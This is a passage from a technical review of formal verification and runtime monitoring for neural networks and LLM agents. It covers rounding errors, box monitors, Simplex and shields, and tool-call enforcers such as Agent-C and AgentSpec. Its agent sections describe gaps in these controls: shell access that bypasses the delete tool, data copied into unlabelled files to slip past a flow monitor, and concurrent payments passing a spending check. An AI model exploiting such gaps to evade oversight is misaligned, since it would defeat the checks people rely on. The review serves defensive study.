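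That first version joined the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, a yearly contest for software verifiers, and developers fixed many errors before the contest. Version 2.0 joined in 2026, and Manino and colleagues report a more moderate effect. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes that edition, which ran 61 verifiers on 36,402 C tasks but had no separate category for neural networks. The official results (SV-COMP, 2026) include a category for floating-point programs in general, so its scores don't measure performance on network code alone. ESBMC had the highest score in that category, 1,009 out of a possible 2,371, while CBMC scored −785, because wrong answers lose points.

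### Adding a margin for rounding

The simplest way to allow for rounding error is to prove slightly more than necessary, such as that a classifier tolerates changes of 0.1, and then claim only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this margin doesn't guarantee the claim holds for the running code, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor.

A sound margin has to come from a bound on the error. For a sum of n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, rounded to the nearest storable value and without overflow, a standard bound that covers every order of addition is

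error ≤ (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

For the sum with 512 ones, this gives a margin of about 1,026 on either side of 512, which includes the answer 0. However, a wide margin may make a true property impossible to prove. The margin for 1,000 numbers of size 1 is about 0.06, and later layers can enlarge it.

This approach still relies on the deployed code using ordinary 32-bit additions. The Winograd algorithm rearranges the calculation in a way the formula doesn't cover, and some chips store fewer digits. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers should state exactly which implementations their results apply to.

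A verifier that used exact arithmetic would make no rounding errors of its own, but its results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

### Quantised networks

A *quantised* network restricts its weights and activations to evenly spaced values. If both are multiples of 1/16, every product of a weight and an activation is a multiple of 1/256, and so is every sum of these products. If the code's error in computing a sum is always less than 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer. For example, a computed value of 0.7501 becomes 0.75. Jia and Rinard give the general condition that the spacing of the products must be more than twice the largest possible error.

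Integer arithmetic achieves the same result more directly, since integer sums are exact in any order unless they overflow. In *binarised* networks, the most extreme kind of quantised network, weights and activations have only two values. Verification of these networks can be both sound and complete without rounding problems.

The verifier has to analyse the quantised network, because a proof about the original does not apply to it. Users also need to trust the code that rounds values between layers, and either the error bound or the claim that no integer overflows. Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that researchers had studied robust training much less for quantised networks than for ordinary ones.

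### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier may itself have bugs. To guard against them, it can output a *certificate*, a record of its proof that a much smaller program can check. If that checker is formally verified, nobody needs to trust the verifier's thousands of lines of search code.

In the two-ReLU example, the two units cannot both be on. The certificate for that case is the instruction to add x1 − x2 > 0 and x2 − x1 > 0, which gives the contradiction 0 > 0. If only the first unit is on, a violation requires x1 − x2 > 1.5, but adding the input limits x1 ≤ 1 and −x2 ≤ 0 gives x1 − x2 ≤ 1. The checker only has to add and compare fractions and confirm that the certificate covers every case. Larger proofs may contain many thousands of cases, but each can have this form.

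SV-COMP already requires similar records, called *witnesses*, for many kinds of program. But Beyer and Strejček explain that its floating-point category supports them only for violations. A "safe" answer in that category comes with no proof that another tool can check. Manino and colleagues add that the contest checks witnesses with other specialised verifiers, which can also make mistakes.

People who rely on a certificate still have to trust the checker and the translation of the network into inequalities. If that translation assumes real arithmetic, the certificate proves the property only for real arithmetic. Even a valid certificate for the network with the hardest backdoor would not cover what happens when the additions run in a different order.

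### Fixing the order of execution

Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the deployed system, such as a fixed order of operations. The verifier could then follow the same order, precision and rounding rules as the code. Matching the code this way is realistic for a small controller that runs on one processor. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c, which Manino and colleagues used for their benchmark, turn trained networks into plain C code in which the order is explicit. Matching is much harder on graphics cards, which gain speed by splitting sums among many parallel units.

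Even in plain C, the same source code can give different results with different compilers, because the C99 standard lets each implementation decide how accurate its arithmetic and mathematical functions are. The CORE-MATH library provides functions that always return the correctly rounded result, and researchers have formally verified its algorithms. Users still have to trust the compiler to keep the order of operations written in the source, and the processor to follow the rounding rules. They also need to verify the network again if that order changes, even when the weights stay the same.

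## What can a runtime monitor add to a proof made in advance?

A proof made in advance rests on assumptions about the inputs a network will receive and how the machine will move. A runtime monitor can check some of these assumptions while the system operates, so that a fallback can take over when an assumption fails. The monitor can check the network's internal values, its output or the state of the whole system.

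Perception networks are hard to monitor because the right answer isn't available during operation. If a network reports that the road is empty, the monitor can't check that report directly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four indirect methods: comparing the output with a second sensor, applying domain knowledge such as the laws of motion, comparing successive frames, and examining how the network reached its decision.

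The network's own confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. When Cheng and colleagues gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a classifier trained on MNIST digits, it assigned a probability of at least 95% to some digit for about 4,000 of them. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*, though the term has no agreed exact definition.

### Patterns and boxes inside the network

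One kind of monitor uses activation patterns:

1. Run the trained network on its training inputs. For each input, write down a string of bits with a 1 for every monitored unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off.
2. Store all the strings.
3. During operation, compute the string for each new input and reject the input if its string differs from every stored one in more than k places.

If the stored strings are 110 and 011, the monitor rejects 111 when k = 0 and accepts it when k = 1. A *binary decision diagram*, a compact graph of yes-or-no tests, can hold the stored set, so that checking a string takes time proportional to the number of monitored units.

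Patterns record whether a unit is on but not how strongly. The faulty two-ReLU network computes 2 · ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). A monitor that has stored this network's pattern for the harmless input (0.9, 0.2) also accepts (1, 0), which violates the host program's assertion.

A box monitor records the smallest and largest value of each monitored unit instead. Suppose a layer has two units, and three training inputs give them the values (0.2, 1.1), (0.4, 0.9) and (0.3, 1.4). The box is

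[0.2, 0.4] × [0.9, 1.4]

The monitor rejects a new input that gives (0.35, 0.2), because 0.2 is below 0.9. It accepts one that gives (0.25, 1.0), although that pair never occurred in training. Engineers can widen each interval slightly to reduce false alarms.

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) build a runtime monitor for an image classifier. They run the network on the training pictures and keep the internal values for those it classifies correctly. Within each class, a clustering algorithm groups similar values, and a box is drawn around each group. During operation, the monitor accepts the network's answer only if a new picture's internal values lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class.

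The clustering matters because a single box doesn't capture how the units' outputs are related. In the faulty network, let a and b be the outputs of the first and second units. The test inputs (0.9, 0.2), (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.5) give (a, b) the values (0.7, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0, 0). The smallest box around all three is [0, 0.7] × [0, 0.7], which also contains (0.7, 0.7), a point no input can produce. Two flat boxes fit better, one in which a ranges from 0 to 0.7 and b is 0, and another in which a is 0 and b ranges from 0 to 0.7.

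Smaller boxes are not always better, because a box around a single training input accepts almost nothing else. To help engineers choose a box size, *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) divides the single large box into a grid and estimates the share of cells that the smaller boxes cover. It also builds boxes from the inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls in both a "correct" box and an "incorrect" one, the monitor returns "uncertain".

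### Turning a conditional proof into a guarantee

A proof that would otherwise fail can succeed if a monitor enforces its assumptions at runtime. The host program of the faulty network computes t = 1.5 − (2a + b) and asserts that t is at least 0. With the single box, 2a + b could be as high as 2.1, so the proof fails. With the two flat boxes, 2a + b is at most 1.4 in one and 0.7 in the other, so t is at least 0.1. If the program uses the network's output only when (a, b) lies in one of these boxes, the assertion always holds. The input (1, 0) still makes the network return 2, but the monitor rejects it because it gives a = 1, which is outside both boxes.

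The same method works for a large network. Engineers split it at a layer near the output and prove:

if the values at this layer lie in the set S, the final output is allowed

The proof involves only the last few layers, so the number of pixels doesn't matter. It covers every point in S, and the monitor accepts an input only if it gives those layers a point in S. The guarantee therefore covers every accepted input, including unfamiliar pictures and ones an attacker has altered.

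*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* applies this to an Audi network that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and direction for a car. Cheng, Huang and colleagues wanted to show that the network never outputs a direction far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a second, small network to recognise right-hand bends from the first network's internal values. The proof then covers all values in S for which the second network detects such a bend.

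They proved this property but could not prove that the car never steers straight ahead in a right-hand bend. They suspect the fault lies in the Audi network itself. Plain boxes were often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring units. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the second network did little better than chance. The layers near the output had probably discarded that information because it was not needed for steering.

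The guarantee doesn't cover rejected inputs, so the host program needs another way to handle them. An output can also satisfy the specification and still be wrong. For example, a specification might allow a car to steer slightly left in a right-hand bend, which could take it off the road.

A more serious gap can arise if the early layers give a right-hand bend the same internal values as a straight road. The second network then reports no bend, so the proof doesn't apply, and the monitor may still accept the picture because its values resemble ones seen before. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an input shows the condition but the second network misses it, and conclude that the guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ. But γ can understate the problem because it is measured over all pictures, including those without bends. If 10% of pictures show a right-hand bend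 and the second network misses 2% of those, the proof doesn't cover that 2%, yet γ is only 0.2%.

The monitor and the proof must also use the same numbers. If rounding moves a value across the edge of a box, the monitor could accept a point that the proof does not cover.

### How often monitors are right

A proof of this kind doesn't limit how often the monitor rejects a harmless input. If inputs to the faulty network are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two-box monitor rejects 9% of them. Only about 3% of all inputs would have violated the assertion, so roughly two-thirds of the alarms are false.

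Early experiments measured how well boxes detect unfamiliar classes. Henzinger and colleagues used data sets of digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 pictures and German traffic signs, training networks on some classes in each and treating the rest as unfamiliar. They report detection and false-alarm rates only in bar charts, without exact figures. On the digits, boxes in four layers detected more and raised fewer false alarms than a more precise shape, the octagon, in one layer. The boxes also checked the test pictures in 2 seconds, while the octagon took 121. Adding the familiar test pictures to the boxes necessarily eliminated false alarms, since a box never rejects an input used to build it.

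Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for a digit classifier and tested them on 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. Monitors with large boxes raised very few false alarms but missed many pictures of clothing, while those with smaller boxes missed fewer. The output layer was the best one to monitor in the digit classifier, but in a clothing classifier it was usually the fourth from last. The team found no general rule for choosing a layer.

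Clothing is also an easy test for a digit monitor. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding one. It replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score that counts how many monitored values lie outside the nearest box. One version averages this score over the possible classes, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them. The table shows the share of familiar pictures that this version wrongly rejects when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. The other columns give the lowest rate reported for any of the 11 established methods in the comparison.

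| Training pictures | Boxes, very different pictures | Best other method | Boxes, similar pictures | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.1% | 24.3% | 34.0% | 34.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 50.7% | 58.2% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 22.5% | 27.2% | 58.4% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 22.4% | 16.5% | 66.2% | 59.8% |

The boxes compete well with the other methods, but every rate in the table is too high for a car that brakes at each alarm. If one picture in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the CIFAR-10 rate of 20.1% would mean about 200 false alarms for each real one. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more unfamiliar pictures. These tests also measure only whether a picture is unfamiliar, and the network may handle an unfamiliar picture correctly or a familiar one incorrectly.

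Scores also weaken the link to a proof, because a threshold above zero accepts some values outside the box, which a proof about the box alone does not cover. Engineers would have to prove the property for everything the threshold accepts, and that larger set may contain violations.

*LoRA-BAM* (2025) applies box monitors to fine-tuned language models by putting boxes around the internal values that a model produces for its training questions. Rewording a question can change these values enough to trigger a false alarm, so the method adds a training step meant to prevent this.

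### Checking the output

A monitor can check the network's outputs without examining its internal values. The simplest kind enforces a contract directly, as a host program does when it caps N at 1.5. The assertion then holds without any proof about the network, but the cap helps only if the replacement value leads to a sensible action.

Other output monitors check for contradictions over time. Objects do not normally vanish between frames or turn from vehicles into bicycles. In the Uber crash, a rule against label changes could have raised an alarm while the pedestrian's label kept switching, although the car would still have needed a safe response. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes PerceMon, a tool that checks such rules on a stream of detections. Its running time grows rapidly with the number of objects in a frame, which is a problem because crowded scenes often need a quick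 response.

### Simplex and shields

In a *Simplex architecture*, a network controls the machine most of the time, and a simpler, verified controller takes over before safety is lost. A switching rule chooses between them from the state of the system. Let R be the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the system safe. Engineers must prove three things:

- The system starts in R.
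- The fallback never leaves R, and every state in R is safe.
- Whenever the rule leaves the network in control, the system stays safe until the next decision and is then in R, whatever the network does in between.

Together these show that the system is always safe, by the same reasoning as for an inductive invariant. The proof works for a network of any size because it assumes only that the network's commands stay within their physical limits.

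The car in the control-envelope example travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². Its network may now also accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². If it accelerates at that rate for one second, the car covers 21 metres, reaches 22 m/s and then needs another 48.4 metres to stop. The table gives the gap required for each action, depending on how often the rule runs.

| Action until the next decision | Decision every 1 s | Decision every 0.1 s |
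|---|---|---|
| brake at 5 m/s² | 40 m | 40 m |
| coast | 60 m | 42 m |
| accelerate at 2 m/s² | 69.4 m | 42.8 m |

A Simplex rule that runs once a second must take control when the gap falls to 69.4 metres, because the network might accelerate before the next check. If the rule runs ten times a second, that threshold drops to 42.8 metres. An error of up to 2 metres in the measured distance adds 2 metres to each threshold.

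A *shield* checks each action the network proposes and replaces it only if it is unsafe. With a gap of 65 metres and one decision a second, the shield would let the car coast but not accelerate, whereas the Simplex rule would already be braking. The proof for a shield is similar, except that the third condition has to hold only for the actions the shield permits. A control envelope can supply the list of permitted actions. The shield enforces that list during operation, so it also works for a network that failed VerSAILLE's advance proof. Neither a shield nor a Simplex rule ensures that the machine reaches its goal. For example, if the network keeps proposing forbidden actions, the car may stay safe but never move.

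Shields can also act during training, when a network tries out actions that may be dangerous. Cheng and colleagues describe a method that learns an approximate model of the surroundings while it trains the network, so the shield is only as reliable as that model.

### When the model stops fitting

Switching rules also depend on a model. On an icy road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so a rule that waits until 69.4 metres acts too late. A separate monitor can check whether the system's behaviour still fits the model.

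The risk estimates for the taxiing aircraft, for example, assume that the guard on TaxiNet rejects 17.9% of pictures. A monitor can compare this rate with a suspected rate of, say, 50% by keeping a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.5/0.179, or about 2.79, after each rejected picture and by 0.5/0.821, or about 0.61, after each accepted one. If the 17.9% rate is right and the pictures are independent, the expected score stays at 1. By a standard theorem, the score then has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the run. If fog makes the guard reject every picture from the start, the score passes 100 after five pictures.

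*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tests more advanced monitors for models that cover a range of possible environments. In all 148 cases where the environment fitted the model, the false-alarm rate over 300 runs stayed below the chosen limit. This limit covers a whole run, so it is more useful to an operator than a 20% false-alarm rate per picture. But these monitors detect changes in behaviour over time, and a single misread picture may cause a crash before there is enough evidence to raise an alarm.

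### The hybrid ACAS Xu design

The aircraft collision-avoidance networks used throughout this field are compressed versions of large tables from ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. The tables list a score for each possible manoeuvre in each situation. They are an exact specification, which is rare for a learned component, so a monitor can use their entries as its fallback.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes the first such hybrid, built in 2021 by Damour and colleagues, who divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes. For each box, a verifier tried to prove that the network gives only advice that the table allows there. It used the linear-bound method DeepPoly first, then slower exact solvers if that was inconclusive. Where no proof succeeded, the system stored the table's entries for that box. During operation, the system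 looks for a stored entry first and calls the network only if there is none. The study covered one pair of aircraft speeds and one value of the time remaining until the aircraft meet.

Christensen and colleagues built open-source versions for two simplified systems, HCAS for horizontal manoeuvres and VCAS for vertical ones. They compared the networks with the lookup table at every grid point and stored a correction wherever the two disagreed. The last column of the table below shows the memory needed to store every answer in a plain array, calculated from the number of grid points at one byte each.

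| System | Networks | Corrections | Total | Points the networks get right | Plain array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB | 4.76 MiB | 99.65% | 2.1 MiB |
| VCAS | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB | 222.83 MiB | 97.77% | 34.8 MiB |

The hybrid returns the right advice at every grid point, but for these two systems a plain array would do the same with less memory. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a better format could reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB, but the array could also shrink to about 17 MiB, since four bits are enough to store one of nine advisories. Their reported saving is large because they compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for ACAS Xu, which covers far more situations. They stress that their results do not predict the size of a full system, which would have around 1.2 billion states in each part of the horizontal table. A plain array of that size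 would not fit in a current flight computer with 512 MB of memory, but nobody has yet shown that a hybrid would.

The two versions also guarantee different things. Damour's proofs cover every point inside a verified box, including those between grid points. The 2026 version rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, while the original tables interpolate between scores, so its advice can differ from theirs between grid points. Its guarantee does not cover that difference.

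This task may not need a network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compresses the tables without changing any answer. Binary decision diagrams are also used to store activation patterns, and safety properties can be checked directly on them.

### What aviation guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in a concept paper on machine learning. The second issue dates from 2024, and a proposed third issue, which covers artificial intelligence more generally, was still open for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote in August 2026. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are jointly preparing AS6983.

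According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA asks applicants to bound how well a model will perform on new inputs. Applicants must also verify both the trained model and the version that will run on the aircraft against their requirements, and show that the model behaves stably throughout its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. In its paper, EASA accepts that statistical bounds are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. The hybrid avoids that problem because a complete comparison with the table tests every grid point.

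These requirements concern evidence gathered before the aircraft flies. A monitor helps an applicant meet them if it is part of the design and the applicant can show that the monitored system is correct. An alarm with a good average detection rate would not be enough to show this. The hybrid's developers, not EASA, say that it meets the agency's objectives. Their claim depends on having a finite table of right answers, which TaxiNet and other camera networks lack.

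A review that Christensen and colleagues cite found that no single method is sufficient at every level of risk. Formal verification, monitoring and design restrictions each satisfy only some of the requirements. Developers have so far shown that learned components can fit conventional aviation processes up to level C, the middle of five levels, for a few uses such as recognising runway signs. Level A covers functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

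### Delay and missing fallbacks

An alarm has to arrive early enough to act on. At ten pictures a second, a monitor that waits for three suspicious pictures in a row takes about 0.3 seconds to respond, and a car at 20 m/s travels 6 metres in that time. Waiting reduces false alarms if errors in successive pictures are independent, but the gap required by the switching rule must then be 6 metres longer. The proof must also cover the time the fallback needs to take control.

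Frequent alarms can be dangerous in themselves. A car that brakes sharply for no reason may be hit from behind, so a fallback that is safe on an empty test track may be unsafe in traffic. The model used to prove the fallback safe has to include the other vehicles.

Some systems have no safe fallback. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop as it could on a taxiway. The Audi network was a standby for a conventional perception system, so if that system had already failed and a monitor then rejected the network's output, the car would need a third way to steer or stop. Software agents have a similar problem with actions they cannot undo, such as making a payment, so a monitor has to stop these before they happen.

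## Which of these methods work for agents built on large language models?

An assistant built on a language model is a closed loop, like a vehicle controller, but its learned component is far larger. Qwen3-32B, an open model used in one of the studies below, has about 32 billion parameters, roughly 230 times as many as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. Methods that bound a network's output do not carry over to a model this large, but methods that analyse the host program or check its actions do, because they don't require analysing the model itself.

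### Obstacles to bounding the model

Even with faster computers, a verifier would need a defined set of inputs to cover. For an image classifier, this can be every picture whose pixel values differ from the original by at most 2/255. Text has no equally natural set of similar inputs. Removing "not" from "do not delete the backups" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase may share no words with the original. A verifier could list the acceptable versions of an instruction, but a 20-word instruction with five choices for each word has about 95 trillion of them.

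A language model first converts each *token*, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers. A verifier could bound the model's output for small changes to those numbers, but almost none of the changed lists correspond to text, so the proof may cover only the original sentence. The sentence classifiers in the verification competition are also much simpler than large language models, since they return a label instead of generating text.

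Random sampling causes another difficulty. The model computes a score zᵢ for every token that could come next and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The host program usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities are computed with exponentials, which are never zero, so in exact arithmetic every text has some chance of appearing, including a call that deletes every file. Nobody can prove that the model never writes such a call unless the program excludes unlikely tokens before picking, as many programs do.

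There is also no formula for a helpful reply or an accurate summary. Some narrower properties are easy to define, such as "the reply contains no card number", but the host program can check each reply for those without proving anything about the model.

Repeated testing can still give a statistical upper bound on how often a model or agent misbehaves. If the true rate of violations is p, then n independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. It therefore takes 299 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. A larger model may need more compute for each run, but the number of runs required stays the same. The result holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts, and an attacker can choose very different ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic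 review of 38 studies, found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's whole task.

### Proofs for an arbitrary model

A proof can instead allow for any output from the model. This rarely works for a car, which has to do something at every moment and may crash if it does the wrong thing. But a software agent's host program can often refuse to act on the model's output. It parses the text into one of a fixed set of tool calls with typed arguments and rejects everything else.

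Suppose an agent handles three files, A, B and C. For each file, it can read it, ask the user for permission to delete it, or delete it. It can also finish, which makes ten possible calls. The host program is:

```
approved = none
repeat:
    call = parse(model(prompt))
    if call is read(f): add the contents of f to prompt
    if call is ask(f):
        if user_agrees(f): approved = f
        else:              approved = none
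    if call is delete(f) and approved == f:
        delete_file(f)
        approved = none
    if call is finish: stop
```

A model checker needs to check only 52 cases, not all 10¹⁰ possible sequences of ten calls. The variable `approved` has four possible values. From each value, the three "ask" calls have two outcomes each and the other seven calls have one, which gives 13 outcomes per value. In all 52 cases, the program deletes a file only if `approved` contains its name, and only the user's agreement can put it there. The system property "no deletion without approval" therefore holds whatever the language model writes, even if an attacker changes the prompt or the developer replaces the model.

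This doesn't show that the agent does its job, since a model that reads file A over and over also satisfies the property. The approval must also be genuine. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) points out that a model's claim that the user approved an action is not evidence that the user did, so the program has to ask the user itself.

Ferrando proves a general version of this argument, which applies to any rule that a check can enforce one action at a time. It has four conditions:

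- Every action passes through a point where the program can hold it back.
- The program handles actions one at a time, so each check uses the true history.
- The check rejects every action that would break the rule.
- If the check rejects an action or fails to run, the action does not happen.

The rule holds before the agent has acted, and it still holds after each action that the program releases. This guarantee requires that every action go through the program and that the program check actions one at a time. Real agents can easily break these conditions. An agent with access to a command line can delete a file without using the "delete" call. If the rule limits spending to £100 a day and the program checks two payments of £60 at the same moment, it may approve both.

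### Agent-C

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a tool that works this way. Developers use a small language with five basic forms to write rules about the order of tool calls.

| Form | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Forall | every call to tool P meets a condition |
| Exists | at least one call to P meets a condition |
| Before | whenever the agent calls P, it has already called Q |
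| After | whenever the agent calls P, it later calls Q |
| Seq | the agent calls P and later calls Q |

The last three forms can also include conditions on the calls, and some rules can refer to earlier tool outputs or stored data. For example, a rule for a shop's assistant requires that the agent identify the customer by e-mail address before it looks up an order, and that the order belong to that customer.

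Before executing a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses the Z3 solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. It checks continuations because a rule such as "after opening a file, close it" can only be satisfied by a later call. If no continuation works, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With an open model, it can go back to an earlier point in the generated text. Commercial services don't provide all the token probabilities, so Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt, which costs more.

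Kamath and colleagues prove that Agent-C never releases a call that makes the rules impossible to satisfy, and that every run that ends normally satisfies them. The guarantee is weaker for "After" rules, because Agent-C cannot force the model to close the file. If the model tries to finish too early, the run ends with an error and the file may stay open. The guarantee also assumes that no other process changes the stored data.

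A formal rule may leave out part of the policy it represents. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published rule accepts the original method or any payment name that contains "gift_card". It does not check that the customer already has the card, so the refund tool must do that.

The team tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. Conformance measures how well the agent followed the policy, and utility is the share of tasks it completed while doing so.

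| Model | Conformance without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

Perfect conformance follows from the theorem if the rules express the policy correctly, so the utility figures are more informative. Enforcing the rules slightly increased the number of tasks completed properly. But utility leaves out tasks that an agent completed by breaking the policy, so these figures don't show how the total number of completed tasks changed.

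Qwen3-32B gained more. Its utility on the retail tasks rose from 25.52% without a guard to 53.31% with Agent-C. DynaGuard, a language model that judges each action against a policy written in English, reduced utility to 9.57%.

### Information flow and the e-mail rule

Approval rules control which actions an agent may take, while *information-flow* rules control where data may go. Each value carries a label, such as "public" or "confidential". Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the model's answer, so a cautious host program gives the answer the strictest label in the prompt. The interpreter in *The LLMbda Calculus* enforces such rules.

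Suppose an e-mail agent has to follow the rule "after reading a confidential file, send nothing outside the company". A runtime monitor for this rule needs only two states, "open" and "restricted". It starts in "open", moves to "restricted" when the agent reads a confidential file, and blocks outside messages from then on. In logical form, the rule is:

send outside → not (at some earlier time, read confidential)

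The following trace has five events.

| Event | State afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1. read the public price list | open | allow |
| 2. send a quote to a customer | open | allow |
| 3. read the confidential salary file | restricted | allow |
| 4. send a summary to a colleague | restricted | allow |
| 5. send a meeting time to a customer | restricted | block |

Event 5 may be harmless, since the message contains only a meeting time. The monitor blocks it because the salaries were in the prompt and could have influenced the text. An agent that reads one confidential file therefore can't write to any customer for the rest of the session. The host program can limit this restriction by generating outside messages in a separate model call whose prompt contains nothing confidential. The monitor then has to keep a separate state for each prompt.

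The monitor fails if the trace does not record where data came from. Suppose another program copied the salaries into an ordinary file, notes.txt, which the agent reads at event 3. The trace records only that the agent read notes.txt, so the monitor stays in the "open" state and allows any later message, even one that contains the salaries.

Ferrando proves that no monitor can solve this problem. If a monitor can't distinguish two histories that require different answers, it must be wrong about one of them. A monitor could block outside messages after every read, but it would then also block the harmless quote at event 2.

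Ferrando also shows this in an experiment with an agent that responds to computer incidents. The rule allows a report about an incident only if someone has approved that incident. With the full trace, the monitors blocked all six unsafe requests to send a report and allowed both safe ones. After Ferrando removed the incident's identity from the events, approval for one incident allowed a report about another. When the monitor received events from only one of the system's two interfaces, it received no record of any approval, so it blocked both safe reports.

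### Rules for single actions

*AgentSpec* uses a simpler kind of rule, which contains a trigger, some conditions and a response. The e-mail rule could be:

```
rule @no_outside_mail
trigger send_email
check recipient_is_outside
      has_read_confidential
enforce stop
end
```

Each condition in AgentSpec is a Python function that can examine the agent's history, so AgentSpec can enforce rules about that history. However, these hand-written functions are harder to analyse than a formula. AgentSpec can respond by stopping, asking the user, taking a predefined action or having the model reconsider.

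Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs code. They gave the agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, and it tried to run a program for 422 of them. The 58 programs in two of the categories did not contain the flaw that the instructions asked for. AgentSpec's rules flagged 333 of the other 364 programs (91%). Of the 31 they did not flag, 22 were in the side-channel category, which covers flaws that can let an attacker infer secrets indirectly. The researchers reviewed the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

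The same tool also controlled a simulated household robot, which was given ten categories of dangerous instructions, such as those that could break something. The robot carried out up to 79% of the instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. The share of safe tasks it completed also fell, from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule covered 96 of the 250 dangerous situations by allowing the robot to pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, such as houseplants.

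The people who wrote these rules had descriptions of the risks, so the results measure how well AgentSpec handles anticipated dangers. Checking the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task. Asking a person or a language model for a decision takes much longer than checking the conditions.

The team also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the household robot, these had 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, so few of their alarms were false, but they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous cases. One rule banned all pouring, even to water a plant. Another did not cover the danger of putting a kettle full of wine on a stove.

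### Predicting a violation

A series of actions can cause harm even if each action is safe on its own. For example, a household robot may turn on the stove and then leave the kitchen to fetch a parcel. If a rule forbids leaving the stove unattended for more than ten minutes, a check that reacts only when the time runs out may be too late.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, try to predict such violations. Their tool describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often past runs moved from one situation to another and uses the counts to build a Markov chain, like the one for the taxiing aircraft. The probability of moving from situation i to situation j is

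(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

where nᵢⱼ is the number of times this move occurred, nᵢ is the number of moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of different moves possible from i. Adding 1 gives every possible move some probability, even if it never occurred in the recorded runs. PRISM then computes the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If this falls below a chosen threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

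The team tested the method on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warning the agent gave a much better balance between safety and task completion than stopping it, but a warning guarantees nothing because the model can ignore it. The first row adds up to 100%, so the study apparently counted every unmonitored run as either unsafe or completed. If so, 38% of the runs with warnings were neither, as were 87% of the runs at the strictest stopping threshold. The monitor therefore prevented many unsafe runs without the agent completing the task.

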